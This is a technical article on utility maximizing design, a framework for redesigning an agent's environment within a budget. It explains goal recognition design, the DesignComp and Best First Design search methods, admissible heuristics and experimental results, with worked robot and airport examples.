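# Utility maximizing design: Sarah Keren's framework for redesigning environments by heuristic search

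## From goal recognition to redesign for a shared reward, 2014 to 2017

Utility maximizing design (UMD) is an artificial intelligence framework for deciding how to change a physical or virtual environment before an agent acts in it. The designer can make only a limited number of changes and looks for those that best serve a stated objective. For example, the designer might remove a chair from a cleaning robot's environment or add a barrier to an airport used by passengers. Sarah Keren, a computer scientist then at the Technion in Haifa, introduced the framework in 2017 with Avigdor Gal and Erez Karpas, also of the Technion, and Luis Pineda and Shlomo Zilberstein of the University of Massachusetts Amherst. It grew out of Keren's doctoral work on a narrower problem, goal recognition design. By 2019 Keren was working on variants of UMD as a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, according to a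 conference tutorial by Keren and Yeoh (2019), *Goal Recognition Design*.

UMD keeps the agent's way of choosing actions fixed and searches for a better environment, whereas most planning research takes the environment as given and looks for the best behavior in it.

### Planning and search in brief

The 2017 papers model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Below, "environment" means the states, actions, outcome probabilities and starting state, without the rewards.

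Because actions can misfire, a fixed list of moves is no use to the agent. It needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. If f(s, a, s′) is the probability of reaching state s′ by taking action a in state s, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step, then the value of following a policy π from state s is

V(s) = Σ f(s, π(s), s′) · [R(s, π(s), s′) + γ V(s′)],

where the sum runs over all next states s′ and γ, the discount factor, makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. An optimal policy makes this value as high as possible from every state. When steps carry costs instead of rewards, the same equation with the sign reversed gives the expected cost. Suppose a move costs 1 and fails half the time, leaving the agent where it was. Its expected cost C then satisfies C = 1 + ½C, so C = 2. With a failure probability of p the answer is 1/(1 − p).

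The designer searches through combinations of changes, and the standard method is best-first search. The algorithm keeps a list of partial solutions, each with an estimate, called a heuristic, of the best result it could still lead to. It repeatedly takes the most promising entry, extends it by one step in every possible way and puts the extensions back on the list. A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates a cost or underestimates a reward.

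Admissibility makes it safe to stop when a finished solution reaches the top of the list. Suppose that solution has a known cost of 6. Every other entry has an estimated cost of at least 6, and true costs are never below the estimates, so nothing left on the list can cost less. A pessimistic heuristic doesn't guarantee this, because it might give an estimate of 7 to a solution whose true cost is 5. The best-known algorithm of this family is A*, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968.

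### Environment design and policy teaching

The general idea of designing an environment for an agent one cannot command came from Harvard. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) considered an "interested party" whose welfare depends on what someone else does, such as a teacher with a careless student and a limited supply of gold stars. They modeled the student as an agent solving an MDP. The teacher can add rewards to states, but not punishments, and the expected total of these added rewards that the student collects must stay under a fixed limit. They called this policy teaching.

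Zhang and Parkes proved that finding the best incentives is NP-hard even when the teacher knows the agent's rewards exactly, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. They did this by showing that the knapsack problem, packing the most valuable items under a weight limit, can be turned into a case of policy teaching. They attributed the difficulty to the teacher's indirect control, since the teacher chooses the incentives but the agent chooses the policy on which the teacher's payoff depends.

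In 2009 Zhang, Chen and Parkes, in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, turned this into a template, with policy teaching as its first instance. An environment design problem has an environment, a model of how the agent decides, a set of possible changes, a condition on which changes are admissible, a function that maps each change to the resulting environment, and a goal function that scores the outcome for the interested party. Their example is a website whose owner rearranges the page's modules so that visitors contribute more. The owner generally does not know the visitors' preferences and has to infer them from how they respond to successive changes.

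In their template, Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent indifferent between several decisions picks the one worst for the interested party, so the designer maximizes the worst case. They also note that the goal function may depend on the agent's preferences, because the designer may be altruistic, but the rest of their paper considers only goals that depend on the agent's decision and the change to the environment.

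### Goal recognition design

Keren's work on redesign grew out of goal recognition, the task of inferring an agent's goal from the actions it has taken so far. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) proposed changing the environment before anyone acts, so that any agent in it reveals its goal as early as possible. This approach is called goal recognition design (GRD).

To do that, they needed to measure how long an agent can keep its goal hidden. They called a sequence of actions non-distinctive if it could begin an optimal plan for at least two goals. The worst case distinctiveness (WCD) of an environment is the length of its longest non-distinctive sequence or, where actions differ in cost, the highest cost an agent can incur before its goal is certain.

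Their example is an airport hall laid out as a grid. A passenger enters at the middle of one side and heads for one of two gates on the far side, domestic flights to the left or international flights to the right. Each gate is four steps ahead and two steps across, so a shortest route takes those six steps in any order. A passenger can walk straight ahead for four steps before having to turn, and until then an observer cannot tell which gate it will be, so the WCD is 4. A barrier directly in front of the entrance forces the first step to be sideways. An optimal passenger steps toward the chosen gate, which reveals it immediately and reduces the WCD to 0. Both gates are still six steps away.

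Keren and colleagues allowed only the removal of actions and required that the shortest route to every goal keep its length. Among the designs that met this requirement, they wanted the one with the lowest WCD and, if several tied, the one with the fewest removals. They also drew a layout with more barriers that brings the WCD to 0, but rejected it in favor of the single barrier.

Computing the WCD is a problem in itself because it depends on all the optimal plans for all the goals. Keren and colleagues found a way to solve it with an ordinary planning program. Suppose two passengers start together and head for different gates, and their combined step count is reduced slightly for every step they take together. The joint plan with the lowest total keeps them together for as long as possible, and the length of the shared stretch is the WCD. The reduction has to be too small to make a detour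 worthwhile. In the airport, any reduction below one sixth of a step works, because the passengers can share at most six steps and so save less than one step in total. With more than two goals, the method solves one such problem for each pair. DesignComp, one of the two solution methods of 2017, also rewrites a design question so that an existing planner can solve it.

The 2014 model rests on three assumptions: agents act optimally, actions have certain outcomes, and everyone can observe everything. The airport result depends on them. In *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (2019), Keren, Gal and Karpas let passengers waste up to two steps. The WCD of the open hall then rises to 6, the single barrier no longer lowers it, and it takes three barriers to bring it to 0. Uncertain outcomes cause a different problem. Their 2020 survey, also titled *Goal Recognition Design*, describes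 a version of the hall in which a passenger ends up in the intended cell only 80% of the time. A step to the right then proves nothing about the passenger's goal, since it may have been an accident. Christabel Wayllace and colleagues had extended GRD to such stochastic environments in 2016, using MDPs, so work on redesign under uncertainty predates the 2017 papers.

### One model with two special cases

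In *Redesigning Stochastic Environments for Maximized Utility*, Keren, Gal and colleagues (2017) presented UMD as a model that covers both helping an agent and revealing its goal. The designer and the agent each have a utility, and the relation between the two determines the kind of problem. In GRD the utilities are independent. The passenger wants a short walk, the security officer wants early warning, and neither cares about the other's aim. In equi-reward utility maximizing design (ER-UMD) the two utilities are the same, so the designer wants only for the agent to do well.

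ER-UMD and GRD are related, but neither objective reduces to the other. ER-UMD is therefore not a generalization of GRD, even though it came later and allows uncertain outcomes and arbitrary changes, which the first GRD model did not. In the airport example, a passenger needs six steps with or without the barrier, so an ER-UMD designer has no reason to build it, while for the GRD designer it is the entire solution. The useful changes also differ. GRD at first allowed only the removal of actions, which can never help an agent that already plans optimally, because every policy available after the removal was available before it.

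A shared reward also removes a complication of policy teaching, in which the teacher and the agent maximize different quantities, so the teacher has to predict the agent's choice and then evaluate it by a different standard. In ER-UMD the designer and the agent maximize the same reward, so choosing changes and choosing a policy become a single maximization over both. Ties between policies also stop mattering, because the designer is indifferent whenever the agent is and has no worst case to guard against.

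In *Equi-Reward Utility Maximizing Design in Stochastic Environments*, Keren, Pineda and colleagues (2017) explicitly present their problem as a case of environment design in which the designer is altruistic. They adopt Zhang and Parkes's notation but change what the designer can modify. An ER-UMD designer alters the environment and leaves the rewards unchanged, whereas a policy teacher alters the rewards.

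### The ER-UMD model

An ER-UMD problem ω has six parts, written ⟨ε⁰, R, γ, Δ, F, Φ⟩. The right-hand column gives an instance for the cleaning robot that is the running example in the 2017 paper.

| Part | Meaning | Cleaning robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ε⁰, initial environment | States, actions, outcome probabilities and starting state before any change | The room as it stands |
| R, reward function | What the agent gains or loses by each step from one state to another | −1 for every attempted move |
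| γ, discount factor | The weight of later rewards, above 0 and at most 1 | 1: late moves cost as much as early ones |
| Δ, modifications | A finite set of atomic changes that the designer can make | Remove a chair; lay a high-friction tile |
| F, transition function | The environment that results from applying a modification to an environment | The same room without the chair |
| Φ, constraint function | 1 for every permitted sequence of modifications, 0 for every other | 1 for sequences of at most two modifications |

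Write V*(ω) for the expected reward of an optimal policy from the starting state, and ω_d for the problem after the designer has applied a sequence of modifications d. The objective is to find

argmax V*(ω_d) over all sequences d with Φ(d) = 1.

If each modification has a cost to the designer, the cost of a sequence is the sum of the costs of its modifications. Among sequences that serve the agent equally well, the designer wants the one with the lowest total cost.

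The model allows any kind of modification, but the ones that Keren and colleagues discuss in 2017 fall into a few types. Some change the starting state. In benchmark problems from the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs, the designer could move a truck before deliveries begin or leave spare tires along a road. Some change the available actions, for instance by connecting two places that the agent could not move between before. Others change the probabilities of outcomes, for instance by making a flat tire less likely or a robot arm less prone to drop a block. This last type has no counterpart in deterministic environments, and Keren and colleagues present it as a source of subtle modifications.

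A single physical change can be of more than one type. The authors note that removing a chair may open a shortcut for the robot and also a way into a corner where it gets stuck. An optimal robot would never choose to enter that corner, so the corner is a danger only if the robot can slip into it. In that case, removing the chair adds new moves and also changes the possible outcomes of the old ones, which can leave the robot worse off.

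A solution is a sequence of modifications rather than a set because order can matter. For example, a designer can add a docking station only after adding a power outlet. If no modification depends on another, a set is enough.

The constraint function Φ enforces the design budget. In the 2017 experiments, the budget is a number B, and Φ returns 0 for any sequence of more than B modifications. Φ could also limit total cost or forbid particular arrangements of the room, for example to keep it usable for the people who live there. GRD also has a constraint separate from its objective, since the designer tries to lower the WCD but may not make any shortest route longer.

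The designer makes all the changes offline, before the agent acts. The agent then has full knowledge of the modified environment and can plan optimally in it. This is a fair idealization for a robot vacuum in a mapped room, but it would be less safe for people, who may keep their old habits after the environment changes.

### A worked example

In an invented example modeled on the papers' vacuum robot, a robot has to reach a piece of dirt. Its best route takes 7 moves, and each attempt at a move costs 1. Two of the moves start from slippery cells, X and Y, where a move fails half the time and leaves the robot in place. By the formula above, each of those two moves costs 2 on average and the other five cost 1 each, so the expected cost of the route is 5 + 2 + 2 = 9.

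The designer can choose from three modifications: putting a high-friction tile on X, putting one on Y, and removing a chair. A tile cuts the chance that a move from its cell fails from 50% to 10%, so the move takes 1/0.9, or about 1.11, attempts on average. *Efficient Heuristic Search for Optimal Environment Redesign* (Keren, Pineda and colleagues, 2019) uses the same failure rates for its robot. Removing the chair opens a 5-move route that passes through Y and avoids X.

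| Modifications | Robot's best route | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7 moves, through X and Y | 9 |
| Tile on X, or tile on Y | 7 moves, through X and Y | 8.11 |
| Chair removed | 5 moves, through Y | 6 |
| Tiles on X and Y | 7 moves, through X and Y | 7.22 |
| Chair removed, tile on X | 5 moves, through Y | 6 |
| Chair removed, tile on Y | 5 moves, through Y | 5.11 |

With a budget of 1, the designer should remove the chair. With a budget of 2, the designer should also place a tile on Y. Increasing the budget to 3 brings no further benefit because the robot no longer goes near X, so the designer should leave out the remaining tile, given the preference for designs that use less of the budget.

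The tile on X saves 0.89 moves while the chair is in place and nothing once the chair is removed, so a designer cannot score each modification separately and add up the scores. Picking the best modification, then the next best given the first, works here but can fail in other cases. Suppose two chairs block the shortcut instead of one. Removing either alone achieves nothing, so a designer using this method with a budget of 2 will lay one tile and then the other, ending at 7.22 moves, whereas removing both chairs would give 6.

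Guaranteeing an optimal design requires comparing combinations of modifications, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With three modifications and a budget of 2, there are ten possible sequences, including the empty one, if no modification is repeated. With twenty modifications and a budget of 3, there are 7,241, and evaluating each one requires solving the MDP it produces. In 2017 Keren and colleagues proposed two methods for finding the best sequence without evaluating every one. DesignComp turns design and action into a single planning problem, while Best First Design (BFD) searches the most promising sequences first.

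## The first two solution methods, 2017

The baseline in *Equi-Reward Utility Maximizing Design in Stochastic Environments* is exhaustive search, which solves the MDP for every permitted sequence of modifications and keeps the best sequence. Earlier work on GRD skipped part of the search, but that shortcut relied on the assumption that designers can only remove actions, so it does not apply to ER-UMD.

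### DesignComp: design as the first part of the plan

DesignComp turns the design question into one larger planning problem, in which the designer takes the first few actions and the agent takes the rest. This works because the two share a reward.

The method works on problems written in PPDDL, the language of the probabilistic planning competitions. A state in PPDDL is a list of facts that currently hold, such as the robot's position. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the agent can use it, and effects, which add facts to the list or delete them with given probabilities. DesignComp extends the agent's problem in four ways:

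1. It adds a fact called "execution", which is false at first, and makes it a precondition of everything the agent can do. The agent therefore cannot move yet.
2. It turns each modification into a design action with a certain outcome, available only while "execution" is false. Some design actions change a fact about the starting state. Others switch on an agent action that the problem description contains but that is initially disabled.
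3. It adds a timer that runs from 0 to the budget B. Each design action advances the timer by one, and at B no design action is available any more.
4. It adds a free start action that makes "execution" true. From then on the agent can act and the designer cannot.

To change a probability, the designer switches on a second version of an existing action. In the robot example, a tile on Y enables a version of the move out of Y that fails 10% of the time instead of 50%. The old version remains available, but an optimal robot has no reason to use it. In 2019 Keren and colleagues noted that all the modifications in the 2017 experiments, even those that changed the starting state, only added actions in this sense, so none of them could make an optimal agent worse off.

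Any program that solves MDPs optimally can now solve the design problem. With a budget of 2, its solution for the robot is to remove the chair, lay a tile on Y, take the start action, and then follow the 5-move route at an expected cost of 5.11. The actions before the start action are the optimal design, and the policy after it is the optimal policy in the modified room. Keren and colleagues state as a lemma that the best value in the combined problem equals the agent's value in the best modified environment. The lemma holds when the discount factor γ is 1, which suits the shortest-path problems in their experiments. With a smaller γ, their definition would discount the agent's rewards once more for every design action, so design actions would need to be exempt from discounting.

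The idea of planning over changes to a problem came from a 2010 method by Moritz Göbelbecker and colleagues. Their method explains why a planning problem has no solution by finding changes that would give it one. DesignComp adds uncertain outcomes and a budget, and it looks for the best change, whereas the older method only needed to make the problem solvable.

If design actions are free, the solver has no reason to leave out useless ones. With a budget of 3, it could add the pointless tile on X to the robot's room. Keren and colleagues therefore suggest charging a small cost c for each design action. This can also discourage a useful modification, but the damage has a limit. Suppose the best design uses n modifications and leaves the agent with expected cost C, while the solver prefers a design with n′ modifications and expected cost C′. The solver minimizes the total, so

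C′ + c·n′ ≤ C + c·n, and therefore C′ − C ≤ c·(n − n′) ≤ c·B.

With c = 1 and a budget of 2, for example, the solver would remove the chair but omit the tile on Y, because the tile saves only 0.89 moves. This loss is within the limit of c·B = 2. In the experiments c was 0.0001 and B at most 3, so the agent could lose at most 0.0003. The solver loses nothing if designs of different value always differ by more than c·B.

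### Best First Design

DesignComp can use any MDP solver, but the solver treats the designer's choices like any other actions, even though they involve no uncertainty. Best First Design (BFD) handles these choices separately, using a best-first search over sequences of modifications. It solves an MDP only when it needs the exact value of a particular environment.

The search uses two kinds of entries. A design node stands for a sequence of modifications together with everything the designer could still add to it. Its value is an estimate of the best result that any of these designs could reach. An execution node stands for one finished design, and its value is exact, because BFD has solved the MDP for that environment. The algorithm runs as follows, with costs in place of rewards, so that the lowest value is the best:

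1. Create an empty list and take the design node with no modifications as the current node.
2. If the current node is an execution node, return its sequence and stop.
3. Otherwise, extend the current sequence by each available modification that the budget allows. Put each extension on the list as a design node with its estimated cost.
4. If the constraint function Φ permits the current sequence as it stands, solve the MDP for the resulting environment. Put the result on the list as an execution node with its exact cost.
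5. Take the entry with the lowest cost off the list, make it the current node and return to step 2. If the list is empty, report an error.

BFD solves the MDP for a sequence only when it expands that sequence's design node. If a node's estimated value is low enough, the node stays on the list until the search ends, and BFD never computes its exact value. When the order of modifications does not matter, BFD, unlike DesignComp, can also record the sets it has already examined, so that it does not treat "chair, then tile" and "tile, then chair" as two designs.

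Keren and colleagues state as a theorem that BFD returns an optimal sequence if the heuristic is admissible. They omit the proof, describing it as similar to the one for A*. As in any best-first search, it is safe to stop when the highest value on the list is exact, because the estimates are optimistic and the list covers every permitted design still unsolved. Each such design either has its own design node on the list or extends a sequence that has one.

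### The simplified-environment heuristic

BFD needs optimistic estimates that take less computation than the true values. The simplified-environment heuristic produces them by making the original environment easier for the agent. It does this once, before the search begins. To estimate the value of a sequence of modifications, it applies them to the simplified environment and finds the best result that the remaining budget allows there. This is itself a small design problem, which Keren and colleagues solve with DesignComp.

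One way to simplify is all-outcome determinization, which turns each possible outcome of an action into a separate action that always has that outcome. In the robot's room, a move out of Y that might fail becomes two actions, one that always succeeds and one that always leaves the robot in place. The robot picks the first. Yoon, Fern and Givan, in *FF-Replan*, used the technique to plan directly. Their program made a plan in the determinized problem, followed it until something unexpected happened, and then planned again. They pointed out that such a planner does nothing to avoid actions with a substantial chance of leading to a dead end. Pineda and Zilberstein (2019), in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, add that the resulting plans can be arbitrarily worse than optimal. This optimism is harmless in an admissible heuristic, because BFD uses the simplified environment only for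 estimates and computes final values in the real one.

Delete relaxation, another way to simplify, ignores an action's deletions and keeps every fact that was true before it. When a truck drives from one city to another, the simplified problem still counts it as being in the first city, so the truck is in both. Nothing the agent has achieved can be undone, and every plan that worked in the original problem still works.

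Both simplifications only add ways to reach the goal at the same or a lower cost, whether before or after redesign. The best result in the simplified environment is therefore at least as good as in the real one, so the estimate is admissible. The same reasoning applies to other simplifications, such as dropping some of an action's preconditions.

### Tracing BFD on the robot example

With determinization as the simplification, slipping disappears from the estimates and only the number of moves counts. The original route takes 7 moves, with or without tiles, and the route that opens when the designer removes the chair takes 5. With a budget of 1, BFD goes through three entries:

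| Entry taken | New design nodes (estimates) | New execution node (exact cost) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design node, no modifications | Tile on X: 7; tile on Y: 7; chair removed: 5 | No modifications: 9 |
| Design node, chair removed | None, as the budget is spent | Chair removed: 6 |
| Execution node, chair removed | BFD stops and returns this design | |

BFD solves two of the four possible environments exactly. It doesn't need to solve either tile environment, because their optimistic cost estimate of 7 is higher than the exact cost of 6 with the chair removed.

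The heuristic is far less useful with a budget of 2. The designer can start with any of the three modifications and still have the chair removed by the end, so every first step gets an estimate of 5. The best design, removing the chair and laying a tile on Y, has an exact cost of 5.11, so BFD has to expand every design node with an estimate of 5 before it can stop. Even if it treats different orders of the same modifications as one design, it solves six of the seven possible environments, all but the room with two tiles and the chair in place, which has an estimate of 7.

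The answer is still optimal, but the estimates don't reflect the value of tiles, because tiles only prevent slipping and determinization has already removed it. Keren and colleagues report the same weakness for their vacuum robot and suggest combining several estimates. A simplification that kept the slipping but ignored some other difficulty could distinguish one tile from another. Using the least optimistic of several admissible estimates still guarantees an optimal answer, since none of them is too pessimistic.

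### Why the heuristic does not carry over to other objectives

Making the environment easier is safe in ER-UMD because whatever helps the agent also helps the designer. Keren and colleagues warn that it is not safe for GRD and policy teaching, where the designer cares about which policy the agent follows. Making the environment easier can change which policies are optimal, and so make a modification look worse than it is.

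In the airport hall example, suppose the simplification drops the precondition that a cell must be free, so that passengers can walk through barriers. For an ER-UMD designer, this can only shorten routes and make the estimates more optimistic. For the GRD designer, the single barrier in front of the entrance reduces the WCD from 4 to 0 in the real hall, but in the simplified hall passengers walk through it and the WCD stays at 4. This estimate is pessimistic, and a best-first search that relied on it could return the hall without a barrier. In policy teaching, a simplification might likewise make available a policy that the agent prefers to the one the teacher wants, so the estimate would understate the value of a good incentive.

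### Experiments with optimal solvers

Keren and colleagues tested the methods on six domains, or families of planning problems. Five came from the planning competitions of 2006 and 2008: Box World (delivering boxes by truck), Blocks World, Exploding Blocks World, Triangle Tire (driving with a risk of flat tires) and Elevators. They built the sixth, Vacuum, around their cleaning robot. Every domain had at least one modification that changed probabilities.

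For each domain they made ten instances small enough to solve optimally and ran them with budgets of 1, 2 and 3, allowing 30 minutes per run. They solved the underlying MDPs with LAO*, a heuristic search algorithm that Eric Hansen and Zilberstein published in 1998, which can find an optimal policy without evaluating every state. The table shows the average reduction in the agent's expected cost, with the number of solved instances in brackets.

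| Domain | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box World | 28% (8) | 42% (8) | 44% (7) |
| Blocks World | 21% (6) | 24% (3) | 24% (3) |
| Exploding Blocks World | 42% (10) | 42% (9) | 42% (9) |
| Triangle Tire | 44% (9) | 51% (8) | 54% (6) |
| Elevators | 22% (9) | 24% (7) | 18% (1) |
| Vacuum | 15% (8) | 17% (6) | none solved |

The reductions range from 15% to 54%, and a single modification often brings most of the benefit. Because all the optimal methods reach the same expected cost, the reductions measure how much room for improvement the benchmarks had, not how good any one method is.

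The averages cover only the solved instances, so the columns are based on different sets of problems. In Elevators, the average reduction falls from 24% with a budget of 2 to 18% with a budget of 3 because the first figure averages seven instances, while the second comes from the only one still solvable within the time limit. A larger budget cannot make the best design for a given instance worse, because the designer need not use all of it.

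The methods differ in running time. LAO* needs its own heuristic to estimate the agent's remaining cost from a given state, and Keren and colleagues tried three. One assigned 0 to every state, another assigned 1 to every state except the goal, and the third, Min-Min, used determinization. The next table shows average times in seconds for a budget of 2, using the fastest of the three heuristics for each method.

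| Domain | Exhaustive | DesignComp | BFD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box World | 264.7 | 92.1 | 88.0 |
| Blocks World | 28.0 | 17.4 | 17.2 |
| Exploding Blocks World | 161.7 | 30.2 | 85.6 |
| Triangle Tire | 55.0 | 51.1 | 50.9 |
| Elevators | 360.9 | 243.9 | 231.2 |
| Vacuum | 3.27 | 2.13 | 2.02 |

The paper's introduction reports savings of up to 30% over exhaustive search, but its running times show much larger ones. In Box World with a budget of 3, BFD took 70.2 seconds and exhaustive search took at least 235.6, a saving of at least 70%. With the best heuristic, informed search was faster in almost every setting, though the paper says it was faster in all cases. In Triangle Tire with a budget of 3, DesignComp and exhaustive search both took 136.5 seconds, while BFD took 188.3. With the Min-Min state heuristic, both new methods were slower than exhaustive search in Box World.

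These results are weaker evidence for BFD's design estimates than the table suggests. When LAO* used the zero heuristic, BFD took about as long as exhaustive search in most settings (157.4 against 158.4 seconds in Box World with a budget of 1), so the estimates saved little more time than they took to compute. Switching to the heuristic that assigns 1 cut BFD's time to 68.2 seconds and DesignComp's from 163.9 to 70.7, but exhaustive search still took 159.0. The paper does not explain why exhaustive search was no faster with this heuristic.

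BFD was slightly faster than DesignComp in most domains. In 2019 Keren and colleagues attributed this to how LAO* revises its values. In DesignComp, each revision has to travel up through the agent's part of the problem and then through the design actions to a single starting point. BFD solves each environment separately, so the revisions stop at that environment's starting state.

Exploding Blocks World is the clear exception, with DesignComp almost three times as fast. Keren and her coauthors suggest that this is because BFD used delete relaxation for its estimates in these experiments. Delete relaxation ignores the possibility that blocks explode, so the estimates overlook modifications that reduce that danger, just as determinization overlooks tiles.

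### Experiments with an approximate solver

For larger problems, Keren and colleagues gave up the guarantee and combined DesignComp with an approximate planner based on the reduced models that Pineda and Zilberstein had introduced in 2014. A reduced model divides each action's outcomes into primary outcomes and exceptions, and accounts for only a limited number of exceptions. After that many exceptions, the planner in these experiments treated the rest of the problem as deterministic and passed it to an ordinary planning program. The planner had 20 minutes to run each problem 50 times to estimate the expected cost and the probability of reaching the goal. The tests covered ten instances in each domain except Box World, which the planner could not handle.

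In Exploding Blocks World, redesign left the expected cost unchanged but raised the probability of reaching the goal by 0.41 to 0.50, depending on the budget. In Triangle Tire, the cost fell by 7% with a budget of 1 and by 33% with a budget of 3, though the planner completed only three instances with the larger budget. In Vacuum, redesign reduced the cost by 5% to 10% and raised the probability of success by 0.2 to 0.3.

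Keren and colleagues conclude that redesign improved the cost or the probability of success, and sometimes both, for every budget. This is true of the averages, but in Elevators with a budget of 1, the expected cost fell by 25% while the probability of reaching the goal dropped by 0.33, which is a bad trade for most purposes. With budgets of 2 and 3, the probability rose by 0.1 and the cost fell by 30% and 38% respectively.

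An optimal agent could not have done worse, because the modifications only added actions and its old policy was still available. An approximate planner can do worse, because it may choose a new action whose risks its reduced model leaves out. A larger budget can also worsen results by making the combined problem harder to solve well. In Blocks World, the cost reduction fell from 21.2% to 18.6% when the budget rose from 2 to 3, although the planner completed eight instances both times.

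## Faster search over modifications, 2018 to 2019

BFD avoids solving many environments exactly, but it still needs an estimate for every modification it considers. With the 2017 heuristic, computing each estimate means solving a small design problem. Much of this work is wasted because most modifications make little difference to the agent. For example, a room may have dozens of cells where the designer could lay a high-friction tile, while the robot crosses only a few of them.

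In *Efficient Heuristic Search for Optimal Environment Redesign* (2019), Keren and colleagues proposed estimating the effect of many similar modifications with a single computation. One example is a road network in which a limited number of costly sensors can help vehicles detect pedestrians and blocked roads. A sensor in an area with light traffic hardly affects the overall result, so there is little point in evaluating every position there separately.

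### Dominating modifications

The 2017 heuristic makes the environment easier. The 2019 one, called the simplified-design heuristic, makes the modification stronger. A modification δ′ dominates a modification δ if, after every sequence d,

V\*(d·δ) ≤ V\*(d·δ′).

Here d·δ is the sequence d followed by δ, and V\* is the highest value the agent can reach from that point, including through any further modifications the designer can make with the remaining budget. The heuristic uses the value of δ′ as its estimate for δ. This estimate is admissible by definition, since a dominating modification is always at least as good as the original. The difficulty is finding dominating modifications whose values are easy to compute.

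One method, relaxation, uses an idealized version of the modification, such as a tile that removes all chance of a failed move when a real tile would leave a 10% chance. BFD uses the ideal tile only for estimates, so it doesn't have to be possible to make. Keren and colleagues generate ideal versions automatically by making only the new action deterministic, so the other cells stay slippery.

The other method, padding, estimates the value of a modification by applying it together with a group of similar ones. To estimate the benefit of removing one chair, the designer can divide the room into zones and compute the robot's cost with all the furniture removed from that chair's zone. This problem may be no easier to solve than the original one, but BFD stores the answer in a table, called a cache, and reuses it whenever it considers another piece of furniture in the same zone.

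The two methods can be combined. In the robot example, a tile on X has a true cost of 8.11, and the possible estimates are:

| Method | What the estimate assumes | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relaxation | An ideal tile on X | 8 |
| Padding | Real tiles on X and Y | 7.22 |
| Both | Ideal tiles on X and Y | 7 |

Modifications in PPDDL can have parameters, and the designer can use these to form the groups instead of drawing them up by hand. For example, ClearCell(x, y, z) removes the furniture from cell (x, y) of zone z. Fixing z and letting x and y vary gives the group for a whole zone. In their experiments, Keren and colleagues formed each group by fixing the modification's first parameter.

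Padding was inspired by pattern databases, a technique from the 1990s that ignores part of a search problem, solves what remains and stores the answers as estimates. A pattern database relies on the reduced problem being easier to solve, whereas padding saves time only if several modifications share a group.

### The robot example with a budget of 1

With a budget of 1, BFD estimates the cost of three modifications. For the tile on X, it computes the cost with both tiles in place, 7.22, and stores it. For the tile on Y, it looks up that stored value. The chair is alone in its group, so its estimate is the exact cost of 6. BFD therefore expands the chair's design node first, confirms the cost of 6 and stops. As with the 2017 heuristic, it doesn't need to solve either tile environment exactly.

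The cache saves only one computation in a room this small. Suppose the designer could lay a tile on any of 20 cells, 18 of them in corners that the robot has no reason to visit. Exhaustive search would solve 22 environments: the original room, the room without the chair and 20 rooms with one tile each. BFD with padding needs only three different values (9 for the original room, 6 for the room without the chair and 7.22 for the room with all 20 tiles).

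The saving depends on how the modifications are grouped. If the chair and the two tiles formed a single group, every estimate would be 5.11, the cost with all three modifications in place. This is below 6, so BFD would have to solve both tile environments before it could stop, in addition to computing the group's value. Larger groups allow more reuse but give less accurate estimates. As future work, Keren and colleagues suggest computing a more accurate estimate only for groups that improve the agent's result.

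### When padding is admissible

An ideal version of a modification always dominates the real one, but a padded group may not, because its members can cancel each other out. Suppose one modification removes the chair and another puts a chair in the same place. If the group contains both, its estimated cost could be 9, the same as the unmodified room, although removing the chair alone would give 6. With a budget of 1, BFD would then return a tile, at a cost of 8.11, instead of removing the chair.

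Keren and colleagues therefore require a model to be independent, meaning that the order of the modifications doesn't affect the result, and monotonic, meaning that no modification makes the agent worse off. When both properties hold, padding is admissible, and BFD with padded estimates returns an optimal design.

Modifications that only add actions have both properties. Adding the same actions in a different order produces the same environment, and no added action can make an optimal agent worse off. Laying a tile qualifies, and so does removing a chair if the removal only opens new moves. If the removal also changes the outcomes of existing moves, the guarantee no longer applies. Some changes to the starting state also fail to qualify, such as those that delete a fact an action needs as a precondition.

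The 2019 paper's formal definition of monotonicity has a flaw that Keren and colleagues do not discuss. The definition requires that V\*(d) ≤ V\*(d·δ) for every sequence d and modification δ, where V\* includes what the designer can still do with the remaining budget. But every modification uses up some of that budget, and every design still available afterwards was available before, so a further modification can never improve V\*. In the robot's room with a budget of 1, for example, the designer can initially achieve a cost of 6 by removing the chair. Laying a tile on X instead uses up the budget and leaves the cost at 8.11. The room therefore does not count as monotonic under this definition, even though the tile does the robot no harm.

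The condition should instead compare the environments themselves, requiring that the agent do at least as well after the modification as before it, with no further redesign. Keren and the same coauthors defined monotonicity this way in an earlier version of the paper, which Francès, Gnad and colleagues (2018) included in *Proceedings of the 10th Workshop on Heuristics and Search for Domain-independent Planning*.

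Padding must also count a whole group as one modification when calculating the remaining budget. Suppose the budget is 2 and BFD is estimating the value of starting with a tile on X. The designer could then remove the chair and reach a cost of 6. If the group of two tiles used up the whole budget, the chair would have to stay and the estimate would be 7.22, which is too pessimistic. If the group counts as one modification, the chair can still be removed and the estimate is 5.11.

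The proof works with these two corrections. Anything the designer can do after laying one tile, the designer can also do after laying the whole group, and the robot then has at least as many actions to choose from.

### Experiments in six domains

Keren and colleagues compared seven approaches: exhaustive search, DesignComp, and BFD with each of five heuristics. One heuristic was the 2017 heuristic with delete relaxation. The others were relaxation of the modification, relaxation of both the modification and the environment, padding with a cache, and padding of relaxed modifications with a cache. The experiments used the six domains from 2017, with budgets of 1 to 5 and a limit of 20 minutes per run. All the modifications only added actions, so every estimate was admissible.

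The table gives average running times in seconds for a selection of settings. A dash means that the method solved no instance in time.

| Domain and budget | Exhaustive | DesignComp | BFD, 2017 heuristic | BFD, padding and cache |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vacuum, 3 | 229.65 | 425.99 | 28.65 | 5.79 |
| Triangle Tire, 5 | 46.96 | 15.83 | 1.15 | 0.16 |
| Blocks World, 4 | 367.87 | 214.43 | 493.36 | 171.44 |
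| Elevators, 3 | – | – | 98.59 | 22.48 |
| Elevators, 4 | – | – | – | 434.5 |
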